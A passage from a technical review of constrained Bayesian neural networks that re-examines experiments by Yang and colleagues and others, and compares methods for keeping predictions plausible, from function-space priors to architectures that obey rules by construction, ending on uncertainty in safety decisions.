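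The evidence for both versions is a plot of the posterior mean with bands of one and two standard deviations, without a count of violations. If the outputs at an input are roughly Gaussian, about 50 of the 1,000 sampled functions lie outside the wider band there, and these can be different functions at different inputs. The plots therefore support the claim that the mean and most of the predictive mass obey the rule at each input, but they don't show how many of the functions obey it throughout both regions, which would be easy to count.

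### Passing on both sides of a forbidden box

A second experiment in the 2019 paper does show individual functions. The rule forbids outputs between −5 and 3 for inputs between −1 and 1, so a function has to pass either above or below this region. Yang and colleagues used SVGD with 75 particles, and some of the resulting functions passed above the region and others below. The posterior mean would be a poor test of whether the functions follow the rule, since it can fall inside the region even if every function avoids it.

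In the 2020 version, with 50 particles, a few functions still broke the rule. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the repulsive force between SVGD's particles. The shape of the score may also contribute. For a box of this size and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the log score at a sampled input changes by about 13 per unit of output when the output is 1, but by only 0.03 when it is −0.5. A particle that starts deep inside the box therefore gets almost no push towards either edge.

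The choice of approximation also mattered in an example where outputs had to lie between 2.5 and 3 for inputs from −0.3 to 0.3. Yang and colleagues ran it with HMC, SVGD and mean-field variational inference. SVGD again produced small violations. The mean-field posterior obeyed the rule, but its variance was smaller than that of the other two methods at every input. A low violation rate can therefore be partly due to an approximation that understates uncertainty.

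Neither of these examples tests whether a rule makes predictions more accurate. In the 2019 versions, the training outputs came from the function $y = -x^4 + 3x^2 + 1$, which equals 1 at $x = 0$. This function passes through the forbidden box and is also far below the permitted gap between 2.5 and 3. Every sample that satisfies the rule therefore differs there from the function that generated the data, which is acceptable when testing only whether samples satisfy the rule.

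In another small example, Yang and colleagues combined six noisy training points from the function $5\cos(x/1.7)$ with three positive constraints placed around correct values. The posterior followed the constraints but also fitted the noise in the training data, which they describe as overfitting. This is unsurprising, because the noise had a standard deviation of 1 while their regression model assumed 0.1, and correct constraints in a few places did not make up for that error elsewhere.

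### Discarding the samples that break the rule

Rejection sampling turns a soft rule into a hard one by drawing functions from the posterior and discarding those that break the rule. In principle, this needs no special prior. But if only a fraction $q$ of the posterior's functions satisfy the rule, it takes $1/q$ draws on average to get one that does.

Yang and colleagues tested this with 100 particles. Every particle from the ordinary BNN failed, compared with 4% when the BNN had a constrained prior that used only five sampled inputs.

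All 100 particles from the ordinary posterior broke the rule. If we treat them as independent draws, which is only roughly true for SVGD, this suggests that fewer than about 3% of that posterior's functions obey the rule. Rejection sampling would then need more than 30 draws on average, and possibly far more, to get each usable function. With the constrained prior, it needs about 1.04. The constrained prior, though soft, is therefore useful even to a designer who wants a hard rule, because few draws have to be rejected.

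This experiment comes closest to requiring the whole function to satisfy the rule, since a single violation is enough to reject a particle. However, the rule is checked only at selected inputs. Rejection also works badly when the training data contradict the rule, because it discards the functions that fit the data.

### Low blood pressure in intensive care

The first test on real data used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict from nine measurements whether a patient with dangerously low blood pressure received treatment. Treatment meant either fluid or a drug that raises blood pressure. The rule was to predict treatment whenever mean blood pressure was below 65.

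They trained each network on all 298,000 examples, and again on only the 125,000 that the rule doesn't cover. The table gives results on held-out data.

| Training data | Violations, ordinary BNN | Violations, OC-BNN | Accuracy, ordinary BNN | Accuracy, OC-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| No examples below 65 | 0.117 | 0.039 | 0.647 | 0.649 |

The original table has these results the other way round, with the drop from 0.117 to 0.039 under "unfiltered", but its labels appear to be swapped. The "unfiltered" column gives no violation figure for the training set, which makes sense only if that set had no patients below 65. In the text, too, the large reduction comes after filtering.

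When the training data covered the region, the constraint made little difference because the 173,000 examples there outweighed it. The score used Dirichlet parameters of 10 for treatment and 0.01 for no treatment. With these values, raising the predicted probability of treatment from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the log posterior by about 22 at one sampled input and by 2.2 for one treated patient, so a sampled input has about the same effect as ten patients. The designer would have to sample many thousands of inputs to match the effect of the data.

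The data also partly disagreed with the rule. After training on all the examples, both networks broke the rule in about 15% of their predictions on the training data. The labels recorded what doctors did, and doctors had presumably not treated every patient with low pressure, even though the rule says they should. Yang and colleagues regard the prior's weak effect as correct Bayesian behaviour, since enough evidence should overrule a prior.

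These violation figures come from the posterior mean, so they don't show whether each of the 50 sampled networks satisfied the rule. The ordinary BNN also did fairly well without any examples below 65, probably because it had learned from the other patients that lower pressure makes treatment more likely.

The 2020 paper used a harder test. Its rules required treatment for patients with high lactate and low bicarbonate, or with high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output. Yang and colleagues removed the training examples to which the rules applied and measured violations at 5,000 sampled points. The constraint reduced the violation fraction from 0.783 to 0.136.

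This is a much larger improvement than in 2019, and it started from a network that usually broke the rules. About 680 violations remain among the 5,000 points. The two studies used different rules, networks and approximations, so we can't tell from their figures whether the method itself improved. The 2020 result also counts predictions at each input separately, so we can't tell from it how many sampled networks obeyed the rules at all 5,000 points. The 2020 study used a mean-field posterior, which tends to have too little spread.

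### Joint limits and the cost of obeying them

Of these experiments, only the 2019 motion task measured predictive mass. Yang and colleagues predicted four shoulder angles 20 frames (a sixth of a second) ahead from the current angles, velocities and accelerations. They trained on 243 examples from five reaching movements and tested on 142 examples from five other movements. They added noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees to the test angles to imitate cheap wearable sensors. The rule forbade angles outside the recorded range.

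| Measure on test data | Ordinary BNN | OC-BNN |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive mass beyond the limits | 18.4% | below 0.001% |
| Error of the mean prediction | 7.3 | 12.1 |
| Log-likelihood | 101 | −684 |

The constrained model does worse on both predictive performance and log-likelihood, which the caption of the original table calls similar for the two models. Its error is 66% higher. If the log-likelihood is a total over the 142 test examples, it is lower by 5.5 per example, which makes the true angles typically about 250 times less probable under the constrained model.

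The larger error explains only part of this fall. If the predicted standard deviations had grown in proportion to the errors, the log-likelihood would have dropped by about 290 instead of 785. The constrained model was therefore probably too confident for the size of its errors, even though its predictions were anatomically possible.

The strict score may be one cause, because it also penalises permitted outputs close to a limit. The limits were the most extreme recorded angles, so some real movements reached them exactly. The constraint also raised the error on the training data by about a third.

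This is strong evidence that the samples stay within the limits. The forbidden mass summed over all 142 test examples is below 0.2%, so at least 99.8% of the sampled functions stay within the limits at every one of them. But a network that always predicted the middle of each joint's range would also have no violations, so a violation rate is informative only together with a measure of how good the predictions are.

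### Rules that contradict the training labels

Abundant data outweighed the constraint in the intensive-care task, but a fairness constraint outweighed the data in Yang and colleagues' 2020 recidivism task. They used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The network had to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial scoring system used in American courts, had classed a defendant as high-risk. The constraint, which applied to all possible inputs, brought the rates of high-risk predictions for African American and other defendants closer together, but accuracy fell.

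Following the rule was bound to reduce accuracy because the labels came from COMPAS, whose scores differed between the groups. A model that matched every label would have reproduced the difference that the rule was meant to remove. Accuracy against these labels therefore isn't a good measure of how well the model predicts new offences.

The rule outweighed the data here partly because the prior was so strong. This task used the amortised prior with its variances shrunk by a factor of 30 to 40, so any given departure from the prior's mean weights lowers the log prior density by 30 to 40 times as much. The designer therefore largely decides whether the rule outweighs the data, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how strong the prior should be.

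The recidivism task provides little evidence about missing data, since its training examples covered the region where the rule applied. The credit task is a closer test because its constraint concerned people under 35, a group with little training data. The task was to predict serious financial distress within two years, using records of 133,000 borrowers. Yang and colleagues looked at the effort of recourse, or how much people would have to change their finances to get a favourable prediction, and report that the constraint helped young borrowers.

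The score used parameters of 10 for no distress and 0.05 for distress. Each sampled input again counts for about ten labelled examples, so a modest number can determine the predictions for a group with little data. Unlike the joint limits, which describe what bodies can do, this rule expresses a view about how a lender should treat young people. If young borrowers with a given record did get into distress more often, the constrained model would be wrong about them, and its training data would contain few examples to reveal the mistake.

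Both tasks measured predictions for groups of people, averaged over the sampled networks. Two networks could be biased in opposite directions and still produce a fair average, so anyone who deployed a single sample could get an unfair network.

### What the experiments leave untested

Every OC-BNN experiment used radial units and at most two hidden layers, with no more than 200 units per layer. Radial units make the task easier in some respects, because their activations stay between 0 and 1 and fade as the input moves away from the unit's centre. A ReLU's activation can grow without limit, so a function that stays below an upper bound at one input may exceed it further out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small networks, and that sampling more inputs enforces a rule better but requires more computation.

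The only baseline was an ordinary BNN without the rule. One NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues called the lack of comparisons with other constraint methods a major drawback, and another asked for experiments with different values of $\epsilon$. A useful baseline would be a deep ensemble trained with the same score as a penalty. Without one, we can't separate the benefit of the rule from the benefit of Bayesian averaging.

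No independent group appears to have repeated the three-point experiment and counted the violations. *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) reuses the example with the permitted gap between 2.5 and 3, including its ten radial units, but applies its own method. As in the original, the evidence is a plot, which shows the constrained predictions staying in the gap.

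They also compared their method, posterior regularisation, with an adapted OC-BNN on a ReLU network. The true function rises smoothly. Training inputs lay between 0.1 and 0.65, and the 200 test inputs between 0.08 and 1, so the test included inputs beyond the data. The three rules were a lower bound, an upper bound and a requirement that the function never decrease. In the adapted OC-BNN, the designer set a weight for each rule by hand, whereas posterior regularisation constrains the posterior directly and adjusts the weights during training.

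| Method (weights for lower bound, upper bound, no decrease) | Test points above the upper bound | Test points where the function falls | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BNN | 77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| OC-BNN (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 84 | 0.036 |
| OC-BNN (1, 1, 4) | 0 | 83 | 0.0083 |
| OC-BNN (1, 1, 8) | 67 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Posterior regularisation | 0 | 0 | 0.0052 |

If the 200 test inputs are evenly spaced, about 76 of them lie beyond 0.65, so the ordinary BNN probably broke the upper bound almost everywhere past the data. Huang and colleagues tried six sets of weights for the OC-BNN. With each set, the OC-BNN broke one of the three rules at 67 to 86 points, although the downward slopes were tiny, and it had a much lower error than the ordinary BNN. Unlike the forbidden-box experiment, this one shows that true rules can improve predictions where data are missing, even when the network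 doesn't obey them perfectly.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the OC-BNN. Posterior regularisation ended with weights of about 4, 14 and 6, but Huang and colleagues didn't try that combination in the OC-BNN. They tried no weight above 8, whereas the original experiments often used a penalty of 10,000. The result shows that several rules are hard to balance by hand, which is a drawback, but an OC-BNN with different weights might still have obeyed all three.

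The nearest thing to a replication on real data gave a weaker result. In *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 intensive-care task with a newer version of the hospital database, ReLU networks and the same kinds of clinical rule. They did not run an OC-BNN. Their prior, much like the amortised prior, is a Gaussian over the weights, trained beforehand to favour networks that obey the rules.

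Sam and colleagues measured rule violations with a loss that is zero when a network's outputs satisfy the rules. Networks drawn from their prior had a loss of 0.0006, compared with 0.287 under an ordinary Gaussian prior. After training on 2,000 labelled examples, the losses were 0.1619 and 0.1624, a difference no larger than the standard error. The prior had captured the rules almost perfectly, but its effect disappeared from the posterior. They suggest that the rules added little to the information already in the labels.

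This doesn't contradict the drop from 0.783 to 0.136, because their training data included patients to whom the rules applied. It agrees with the 2019 result for the full data set, where the constraint also made almost no difference. A designer who checks a constrained prior before training can therefore be badly misled about the posterior.

Labelled data do not always have this effect. For a double pendulum with friction, Sam and colleagues used the rule that total energy must not increase. Their prior reduced the energy violation from 0.032 to 0.0025 even with 18,000 labelled examples, though the prediction error was slightly higher. The labels obeyed the rule, so fitting them more closely did not increase violations.

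*Functional Gradient Flows for Constrained Sampling* (2024) counted how many sampled functions broke the rule. It used the COMPAS data and a ReLU network with 50 hidden units, whose output had to increase with certain inputs. It compared four samplers, each with 200 particles (sampled sets of weights). Three samplers left at most 0.5% of their particles outside the permitted set, and the fourth left 3% to 6%. But a particle counted as obeying the rule if its average violation over the data was below a small threshold, so it could still break the rule badly at unusual inputs, which contribute little to the average.

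*Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) also stayed within the range of the data. Its constrained BNN and a standard one differed mainly in how well they kept to a voltage rule and a heat-balance rule. The standard BNN showed large violations on the test set because it had no mechanism to enforce the rules. The two networks predicted about equally well, and both had prediction intervals that covered 99% of the test outputs. The constrained network learned to allow some slack on the voltage rule, which the paper attributes to differences in measurement noise between the variables. These physical laws hold for every example, so the rules and the labels favor the same predictions on the test set, and the comparison doesn't test whether the rules would hold where there are no labels.

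## What other ways are there to keep predictions plausible, and what do they guarantee?

Only a network that cannot produce a forbidden output guarantees that every posterior sample obeys a rule at every input, and even then its predictions can be wrong. Most alternatives to the OC-BNN reward plausible behaviour at a finite number of chosen inputs, so a sampled function can still break the rule at other inputs.

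The table lists the main methods, roughly from the weakest promise to the strongest.

| Method | What it enforces | At which inputs | For every posterior sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise contrastive prior | A wide spread of predictions | Training inputs with added noise | No |
| Function-space prior | Resemblance to a chosen distribution over functions | Sampled points | No |
| Simulator prior | Resemblance to a simulator's functions | Sampled points | No |
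| Domain-knowledge prior | A low penalty for breaking a rule | Unlabelled inputs like the training inputs | No |
| Physics-informed network | A small error in a differential equation | Chosen points | No |
| Posterior regularisation | An average violation of zero | A chosen set of inputs | Nearly, at those inputs |
| Conditioning on a linear law | An equation between outputs | Every input | Up to a tolerance, before output noise |
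| Hard-constraint architecture | The exact rule | Every input | Yes |

### Wide predictions at the edge of the data

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, designed the noise contrastive prior to stop networks from being overconfident just outside their training data, but it doesn't forbid any output. During training, they add random noise to each input and push the network towards a wide Gaussian distribution of predictions at the shifted input. The Gaussian is centred on the original label, so the network can become less certain there without moving its prediction.

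The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the wide Gaussian and the network's distribution, and it is much larger when the network's standard deviation is too small than when it is too large. If the means agree, the penalty is 47.2 for a standard deviation ten times too small and 1.8 for one ten times too large.

Nobody can sample all unfamiliar inputs, so Hafner and colleagues sample only near the training data. They hypothesize that the uncertainty will spread from there to the rest of the OOD space, and plots of a one-dimensional task support this. The hypothesis is plausible for their network, in which only the last layer is Bayesian. That layer receives leaky ReLU features, which usually grow in proportion to distance far from the data, so the spread of the predictions grows too. It would not keep growing if the features leveled off.

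In an experiment on flight delays, training started with 10 labelled flights and repeatedly added labels that the network predicted would be informative. Networks with the new prior had much better log-likelihoods on later flights than networks without it. After training on all 700,000 flights, the prior made no difference to the log-likelihood, and the typical error was 24.7 minutes with it and 24.6 without.

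This prior helps detect unfamiliar inputs but can make implausible outputs more common. If a network predicts that a toddler weighs 11 kg with a standard deviation of 30 kg, the predicted probability of a negative body weight is about 36%.

### Priors over functions

Designers can also replace the weight prior with a distribution over functions, such as a Gaussian process that favours periodic functions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, do this by changing one term of the ELBO. Instead of the divergence between two distributions over weights, they use the divergence between two distributions over functions. They proved that this equals the largest divergence that any finite set of inputs can reveal:

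$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sup_{X} \mathrm{KL}[q(f^X) \,\|\, p(f^X)],$$

where $f^X$ is the list of a function's outputs at the inputs in $X$, which they call a measurement set.

Searching all finite sets is impossible, so Sun and colleagues had to choose some. They first searched for the set with the largest divergence, but the resulting networks generalised poorly. Such a set probably lies close to the training data, where the posterior differs most from the prior, so training would not make the network match the prior farther away. They therefore combined random training inputs with random points from the region where they wanted predictions.

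One experiment used 20 noisy observations of the wave $2\sin(4x)$, with inputs between −2 and 2 and a gap in the middle. Each training step also used 40 random measurement points between −5 and 5. With a partly periodic prior, the network continued the wave beyond the data much as the exact Gaussian process did, with slightly smaller uncertainty. The continuation came from the prior, because the network's ReLU units are not periodic. An ordinary mean-field network didn't fit even the observations.

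Sun and colleagues also proved that the method recovers the exact posterior if the measurement sets include all training inputs and can include points from anywhere in the input space. But the proof assumes that the exact and approximate posteriors are Gaussian processes. In practice, the approximation was a finite network, and the measurement points came from a bounded region.

When the prior consisted of piecewise constant or piecewise linear functions, the functions sampled from the network had roughly the right shapes across a wide gap in the data, but they did not seem varied enough to cover all the possible explanations of the data.

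The divergence over functions can also be infinite. A finite network can represent only a small part of the functions that a Gaussian process allows, and the process may give that part a probability of zero. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this by deriving the function prior from a distribution over the network's weights. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) points out that designers turned to function-space inference to avoid weight priors, and uses a regularised divergence instead.

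### Why a match on chosen inputs ends at their edge

D'Angelo and Henning use the ridgelet prior to illustrate the limits of all these methods. This prior is a distribution over weights that makes a network's functions resemble those of a given Gaussian process within a chosen range of inputs. When they compared functions from a Gaussian process with functions from a tanh network of 3,000 hidden units under the matching ridgelet prior, the two sets looked alike only inside that range.

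For a tanh network, this is unavoidable if the process has a stationary kernel. Every tanh unit levels off for large inputs, so every function a finite network can represent does too, whereas functions drawn from the process keep varying at the same scale. Likewise, the output of a ReLU network with one input is a straight line beyond its last kink, so the network in the wave experiment can't continue the wave forever.

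The problem also arises when the network could represent the desired function everywhere. Suppose all measurement points are below 5, and take any function $f$ that matches the prior there. The function

$$f(x) + c \cdot \max(0, x - 5)$$

has exactly the same outputs at those points for every value of $c$. At $x = 10$ it differs from $f$ by $5c$. An ordinary weight prior, which the OC-BNN keeps, at least makes very large values of $c$ improbable. The objective of Sun and colleagues has no weight prior, so it doesn't limit $c$ at all.

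The designer therefore has to choose the range in advance. D'Angelo and Henning compare this choice to training a network on out-of-distribution data to correct its uncertainty.

### Simulators and learned rules

Engineers often have a simulator that is roughly right. In *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) turn such a simulator into a function-space prior. They draw its unknown parameters at random, such as a pendulum's mass and length, and run the simulator at sampled measurement points. They add a draw from a Gaussian process to each result to represent effects the simulator leaves out, such as friction. They then approximate the posterior with a function-space version of SVGD.

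In a one-dimensional example, the method was trained on only two data points from a sinusoidal function, with a simulator that produced sinusoids of various amplitudes, frequencies and slopes. It predicted the function accurately and with little uncertainty. A second method, which fitted the simulator first and then corrected its errors, gave a similar mean but much more uncertainty away from the data. The first method's small uncertainty was justified here because the true function closely resembled the simulator's functions.

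With the simulator prior, a radio-controlled car needed roughly half as many trials to learn a reverse parking manoeuvre. By the tenth trial it parked almost perfectly, while without the simulator it drove away from the target.

The method does not guarantee that individual samples are plausible, and the designer has to decide how wrong the simulator may be. If the added Gaussian process has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the simulator is off by 1 where there are no data, the truth is ten standard deviations from the simulator's prediction under the prior. Leaving out the Gaussian process made no difference on three of the four simulated systems, but on the fourth, the pendulum, it made predictions worse when there were many training examples.

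The domain-knowledge prior of Sam and colleagues can encode any rule a designer can express as a loss. If a network has loss $\phi$ at an input, the prior lowers the network's log density by $\phi^2 / 2\tau^2$, where a smaller $\tau$ makes the rule stricter. Sam and colleagues evaluate the loss on unlabelled inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. This makes the prior useful when labels are scarce, but rare inputs have little influence on it.

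One of their tests did involve a shift. They added a patch to the background of handwritten digits and changed how the patch related to the correct label between training and testing. The rule was to ignore the background, so the loss measured how strongly the prediction changed with the background pixels. The prior reduced this loss from 1.06 to 0.44, so the networks still depended on the background to some extent. It raised accuracy modestly, from 76.4% to 78.2%.

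### Differential equations as extra data

A physics-informed neural network learns from a differential equation as well as from measurements. Training penalises the residual at points the designer chooses. The residual is the amount by which the network's function fails to satisfy the equation. A Bayesian version treats each residual as a noisy observation of zero.

A known differential equation can make predictions precise even when data are very sparse. Suppose an object's temperature above its surroundings, $u$, follows the cooling law $du/dt = -0.5u$. The only measurement is 10 degrees at $t = 0$, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without the law, this measurement barely constrains $u$ at $t = 4$. If the law holds exactly, the predicted value of $u$ at $t = 4$ is $10e^{-2}$, or 1.35 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

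The small uncertainty is justified only if the law is right. If a hidden heater keeps the object at least 2 degrees warmer than its surroundings, the true value at $t = 4$ is 3.08 degrees, about 25 standard deviations from the prediction.

A small residual doesn't always mean a small error either. With the cooling law, a residual of at most 0.1 at every moment causes an error of at most 0.2, because errors fade along with the temperature. For a quantity that grows according to $du/dt = 0.5u$, the same residual can cause an error of 1.3 at $t = 4$ and 29 at $t = 10$. The penalty also controls the residual only near the chosen points. Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona note in *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* that the penalty doesn't guarantee that the law holds everywhere, during training or afterwards.

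Two recent methods combine physical equations with function-space priors, but both still require a choice of where the prior applies. *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026) puts the prior on the network's outputs at selected points and converts each update of those outputs into an update of the weights. According to the paper, the network needs extra input features made of random waves to represent a Gaussian process. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) models how a ship's state changes from moment to moment and applies a Gaussian-process prior to these changes at a fixed set of points.

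### When an average violation of zero binds every sample

In posterior regularisation, Huang and colleagues give each rule a score that is zero when a network satisfies the rule and negative when it doesn't. They require the average score over the posterior to be zero. Since no score can be positive, a network that satisfies the rule can't offset one that violates it. If 99 sampled networks score 0 and one scores −1, the average is −0.01 and the requirement isn't met. An average of zero therefore means that practically every sampled network satisfies the rule at the inputs where the score is computed.

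If $s$ is a rule's weight, $\rho$ a step size and $\bar f$ the average score, the algorithm updates the weight by

$$s \leftarrow \max(0,\; s - \rho \bar f).$$

With $\rho = 10$ and an average score of −0.1, the weight rises by 1. Huang and colleagues reported an average violation of zero for each rule in the comparison with the OC-BNN. This is better evidence about the individual samples than a count of violations by the mean prediction.

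The requirement can't hold exactly if the approximate posterior is Gaussian, because a Gaussian gives some probability to every region of weight space, including regions where networks break the rule. The estimated average comes from a limited number of samples, so it can be zero even though rare violations remain.

### Conditioning on a linear law

Marsh and colleagues build the law into the prediction step, so it applies at every input. For given weights, the network first predicts its outputs $y$ as independent Gaussians with means $\mu$ and a diagonal covariance matrix $D$. Let the law be $Ax + By = b$, where $A$, $B$ and $b$ are known. The residual, with some tolerance for error, is

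$$z = Ax + By - b + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, R).$$

Since $z$ is a linear function of Gaussian variables, $y$ and $z$ have a joint Gaussian distribution. The covariance between them is $DB^\top$, and the variance of $z$ is $S = BDB^\top + R$. The usual formula for conditioning one Gaussian variable on another then gives the distribution of $y$ when $z = 0$:

$$\mu_C = \mu + DB^\top S^{-1}(b - Ax - B\mu), \qquad \Sigma_C = D - DB^\top S^{-1}BD.$$

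For example, a battery's total heat must equal the sum of its reversible and irreversible heat. Suppose the network predicts 10, 6 and 3 for these, each with a variance of 1. The total exceeds the sum of the other two by 1. With no tolerance, $S = 3$, and the correction spreads the error equally, giving 9.67, 6.33 and 3.33. If the total had a larger variance than the other two, the correction would change it more.

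The corrected means satisfy the law for every sampled network, but noisy outputs drawn around them may not. In the example, the correction reduces each variance from 1 to 0.67. The full covariance matrix also correlates the three errors so that every draw satisfies the law. Marsh and colleagues keep only the diagonal of this matrix, which removes these correlations. Independent draws would then deviate from the law with a standard deviation of 1.41, not much better than the 1.73 before the correction.

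With a tolerance, part of the violation also remains in the means. For a single law, let $s = BDB^\top$ be the network's predicted variance for the residual and $r$ the variance of the tolerance. The correction leaves a fraction $r/(s + r)$ of the original violation, so a network that predicts very little output noise at an unfamiliar input gets little correction there.

Marsh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lithium-ion battery with three inputs and eight outputs. They simulated full discharges at six currents and seven temperatures, with 500 points each, and added noise to the outputs. One law concerned the voltages and the other the heat balance. The median violation was more than 100 times smaller than an ordinary BNN's for voltage and more than 10,000 times smaller for heat. Across both laws, the mean violation fell from 175 to 0.0009.

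The network learned a strict tolerance for the voltage law, with a variance of about 0.00001, while the tolerance for the heat law stayed loose, at about 0.14. Measurement noise may not explain the difference, because the data provided almost no information about the heat tolerance: its distribution after training was practically the same as its prior.

Heat violations may have fallen so much despite the loose tolerance because the network's own variance for the heat residual was large. If the correction alone made the violations 10,000 times smaller, the formula implies that this variance was about 1,400. Both 0.14 and any other value that was likely under the prior are tiny by comparison, so it would be hard to tell them apart using the data.

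The test set was 20% of the same simulated grid, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the corrected predictions would be at an unfamiliar current or temperature.

### Architectures that cannot break the rule

The strongest guarantee comes from making outputs obey the rule by construction. *SLP-ProbHard* (Bekele and D'Oria, 2026) has the network predict a distribution over unconstrained numbers $z$, then applies a fixed function that turns any $z$ into a permitted output. For the heat law, the network could predict only the reversible and irreversible heat, and the function would add them to get the total.

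Their main application is river flow. They describe each season by seven flows, from the level the river exceeds 95% of the time to the level it exceeds 5% of the time. These flows can't be negative and can't decrease along the list. One suitable function replaces the negative values in $z$ with zero and then takes running totals. It turns 2, −1 and 3 into flows of 2, 2 and 5.

Bekele and D'Oria put the randomness in the outputs rather than in the weights, but a BNN could apply the same function as its final step. Every posterior sample would then obey the rule at every input, no matter how far the input is from the data or how crude the approximation to the posterior is.

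The choice of function still affects the predictions. If a value of $z$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, it is negative 16% of the time, so the function above gives the lowest flow a 16% chance of being exactly zero. An exponential function would also keep flows from being negative, but it would give a completely dry river zero probability. Both functions satisfy the rule, so choosing the better one requires knowledge of the river.

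The mean prediction can violate the constraint even when every draw satisfies it. For example, if the permitted outputs lie on a circle of radius 1 and the angle has a standard deviation of 1 radian, the mean is inside the circle, only 0.61 from the centre.

This approach doesn't suit some rules. If a rule forbids a band of outputs, the permitted outputs form two separate pieces, and a continuous function of $z$ can't reach both. The designer has to choose one piece in advance or allow jumps. A rule that applies only to some inputs, such as blood pressures below 65, may also make predictions jump at the edge of that range.

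A more general alternative is to predict an unconstrained output and project it onto the permitted set, as ProbHardE2E does for whole distributions. Projection is useful when no simple function describes the permitted outputs.

### Is the narrower uncertainty justified?

Excluding impossible outputs should reduce uncertainty, but many methods also add assumptions that reduce it further. For example, the adult data suggest a weight of 70 kg at 175 cm and a slope of 0.9 kg per centimetre. Suppose the slope's posterior standard deviation is 0.2. We could keep the toddler's predicted weight positive by discarding negative weights from the straight line's predictions, or by using an exponential curve, which is always positive, with the same slope and uncertainty at 175 cm.

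| Model | Central prediction at 80 cm | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −15.5 kg | −53 to 22 kg |
| Straight line, negative weights discarded | 10.7 kg | 0.3 to 33 kg |
| Exponential curve | 20.6 kg | 12 to 35 kg |

The exponential curve has the narrowest range and never predicts an impossible weight, but its range excludes the correct value of 11 kg. Discarding negative weights uses only the rule that weight can't be negative, so the reduction in uncertainty is justified if the original distribution was. The mean of the remaining distribution is close to 11 kg only by luck. The exponential curve also assumes that weight changes by a constant percentage per centimetre, which nobody has checked for toddlers.

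Gaussian conditioning has a related weakness, because the formula for $\Sigma_C$ doesn't include the size of the violation. In the heat example, the variances fall from 1 to 0.67 whether the original predictions broke the law by 1 or by 100. A violation of 100 would be 58 standard deviations, a clear sign that something is wrong with the network, but this can't be seen in the corrected prediction. Recording the size of each correction would preserve the warning. On the battery data, however, the prediction intervals became about 12% narrower without covering fewer of the test outputs.

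True rules can improve both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, posterior regularisation reduced the typical error from 0.48 to 0.07 and the average epistemic standard deviation from 0.059 to 0.040. The typical error therefore fell from about eight times the standard deviation to about twice, so the constrained network was still overconfident, but much less so.

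Bekele and D'Oria compared their method with ProbHardE2E on an artificial problem with linear laws. Neither method broke the laws in practice. Their method had smaller errors, but ProbHardE2E's intervals contained the true outputs more often, at a rate closer to the intended one. The violation rate, which was zero for both methods, does not measure this difference.

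## When can the uncertainty be trusted for a safety decision?

A BNN's uncertainty can support a safety decision if the prior includes a function that is nearly right for the input in question and the approximation preserves the posterior's spread there. Someone also has to check both conditions on the kind of input the decision involves. If every posterior sample makes the same mistake, the spread is small even though the prediction is wrong.

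### A rule for acting or stopping

Suppose a system can either act on its own or hand a case to a person. A handover has a loss of 1 and harm has a loss of 20. If the probability of harm is $p$, acting has an expected loss of $20p$, so the system should act only when $p$ is below 5%. A BNN estimates $p$ by averaging the harm probabilities from its posterior samples.

A hospital might use this rule for drug doses. Suppose the training data contain only patients with healthy kidneys, and the designer's prior fixes the effect of kidney function at zero. For a patient with kidney failure, three posterior samples give harm probabilities of 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%. The average is 1%, so the system gives the dose. But the kidneys clear this drug from the body, and the true probability of harm is 30%. Giving the dose therefore has an expected loss of 6, compared with 1 for asking a doctor.

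More data from patients with healthy kidneys would only bring the samples closer together. The threshold would have to fall below 1% to help, and the system would then hand over most ordinary patients too. A prior that lets kidney function affect the prediction by an unknown amount would work better. The samples might then give 1%, 5% and 30%, which average 12%, enough for the system to call the doctor.

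The approximation could still make the uncertainty unreliable. A mean-field posterior can lose most of the disagreement among sampled networks in a gap between groups of training data, and the kidney patients could fall in such a gap. Exact inference isn't always safer, since HMC's averaged predictions were less accurate than a single network's on some shifted images.

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which uncertainty scores did not reveal a model's blind spot. The researchers trained networks to find tumours in prostate tissue, using either infrared images or ordinary images of stained tissue. The infrared networks were less accurate (76.4% against 83.9%), even though the infrared images contained enough information. Accuracy reached 83.2% when another network converted the infrared images into artificial stained images.

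The infrared networks had mostly learned the average spectrum and ignored the structure of the tissue. Replacing each image with its average spectrum and retraining lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Oh and colleagues then rejected the test images with the highest epistemic uncertainty, using 11 different scores. With every score, this improved calibration less for the infrared networks than for the others. The researchers think unusual tissue structure hardly affected the networks' internal features, so the scores could not detect it. None of the 11 scores measures disagreement between networks, so a BNN might have done better, but only if its samples had not all learned to rely on the average spectrum.

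### Certifying a region of inputs

Testing individual inputs can miss a dangerous one nearby. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* instead calculates a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, the probability that a sampled network keeps its output in a safe set for every input in a region. The algorithm looks for boxes in weight space that contain only safe networks:

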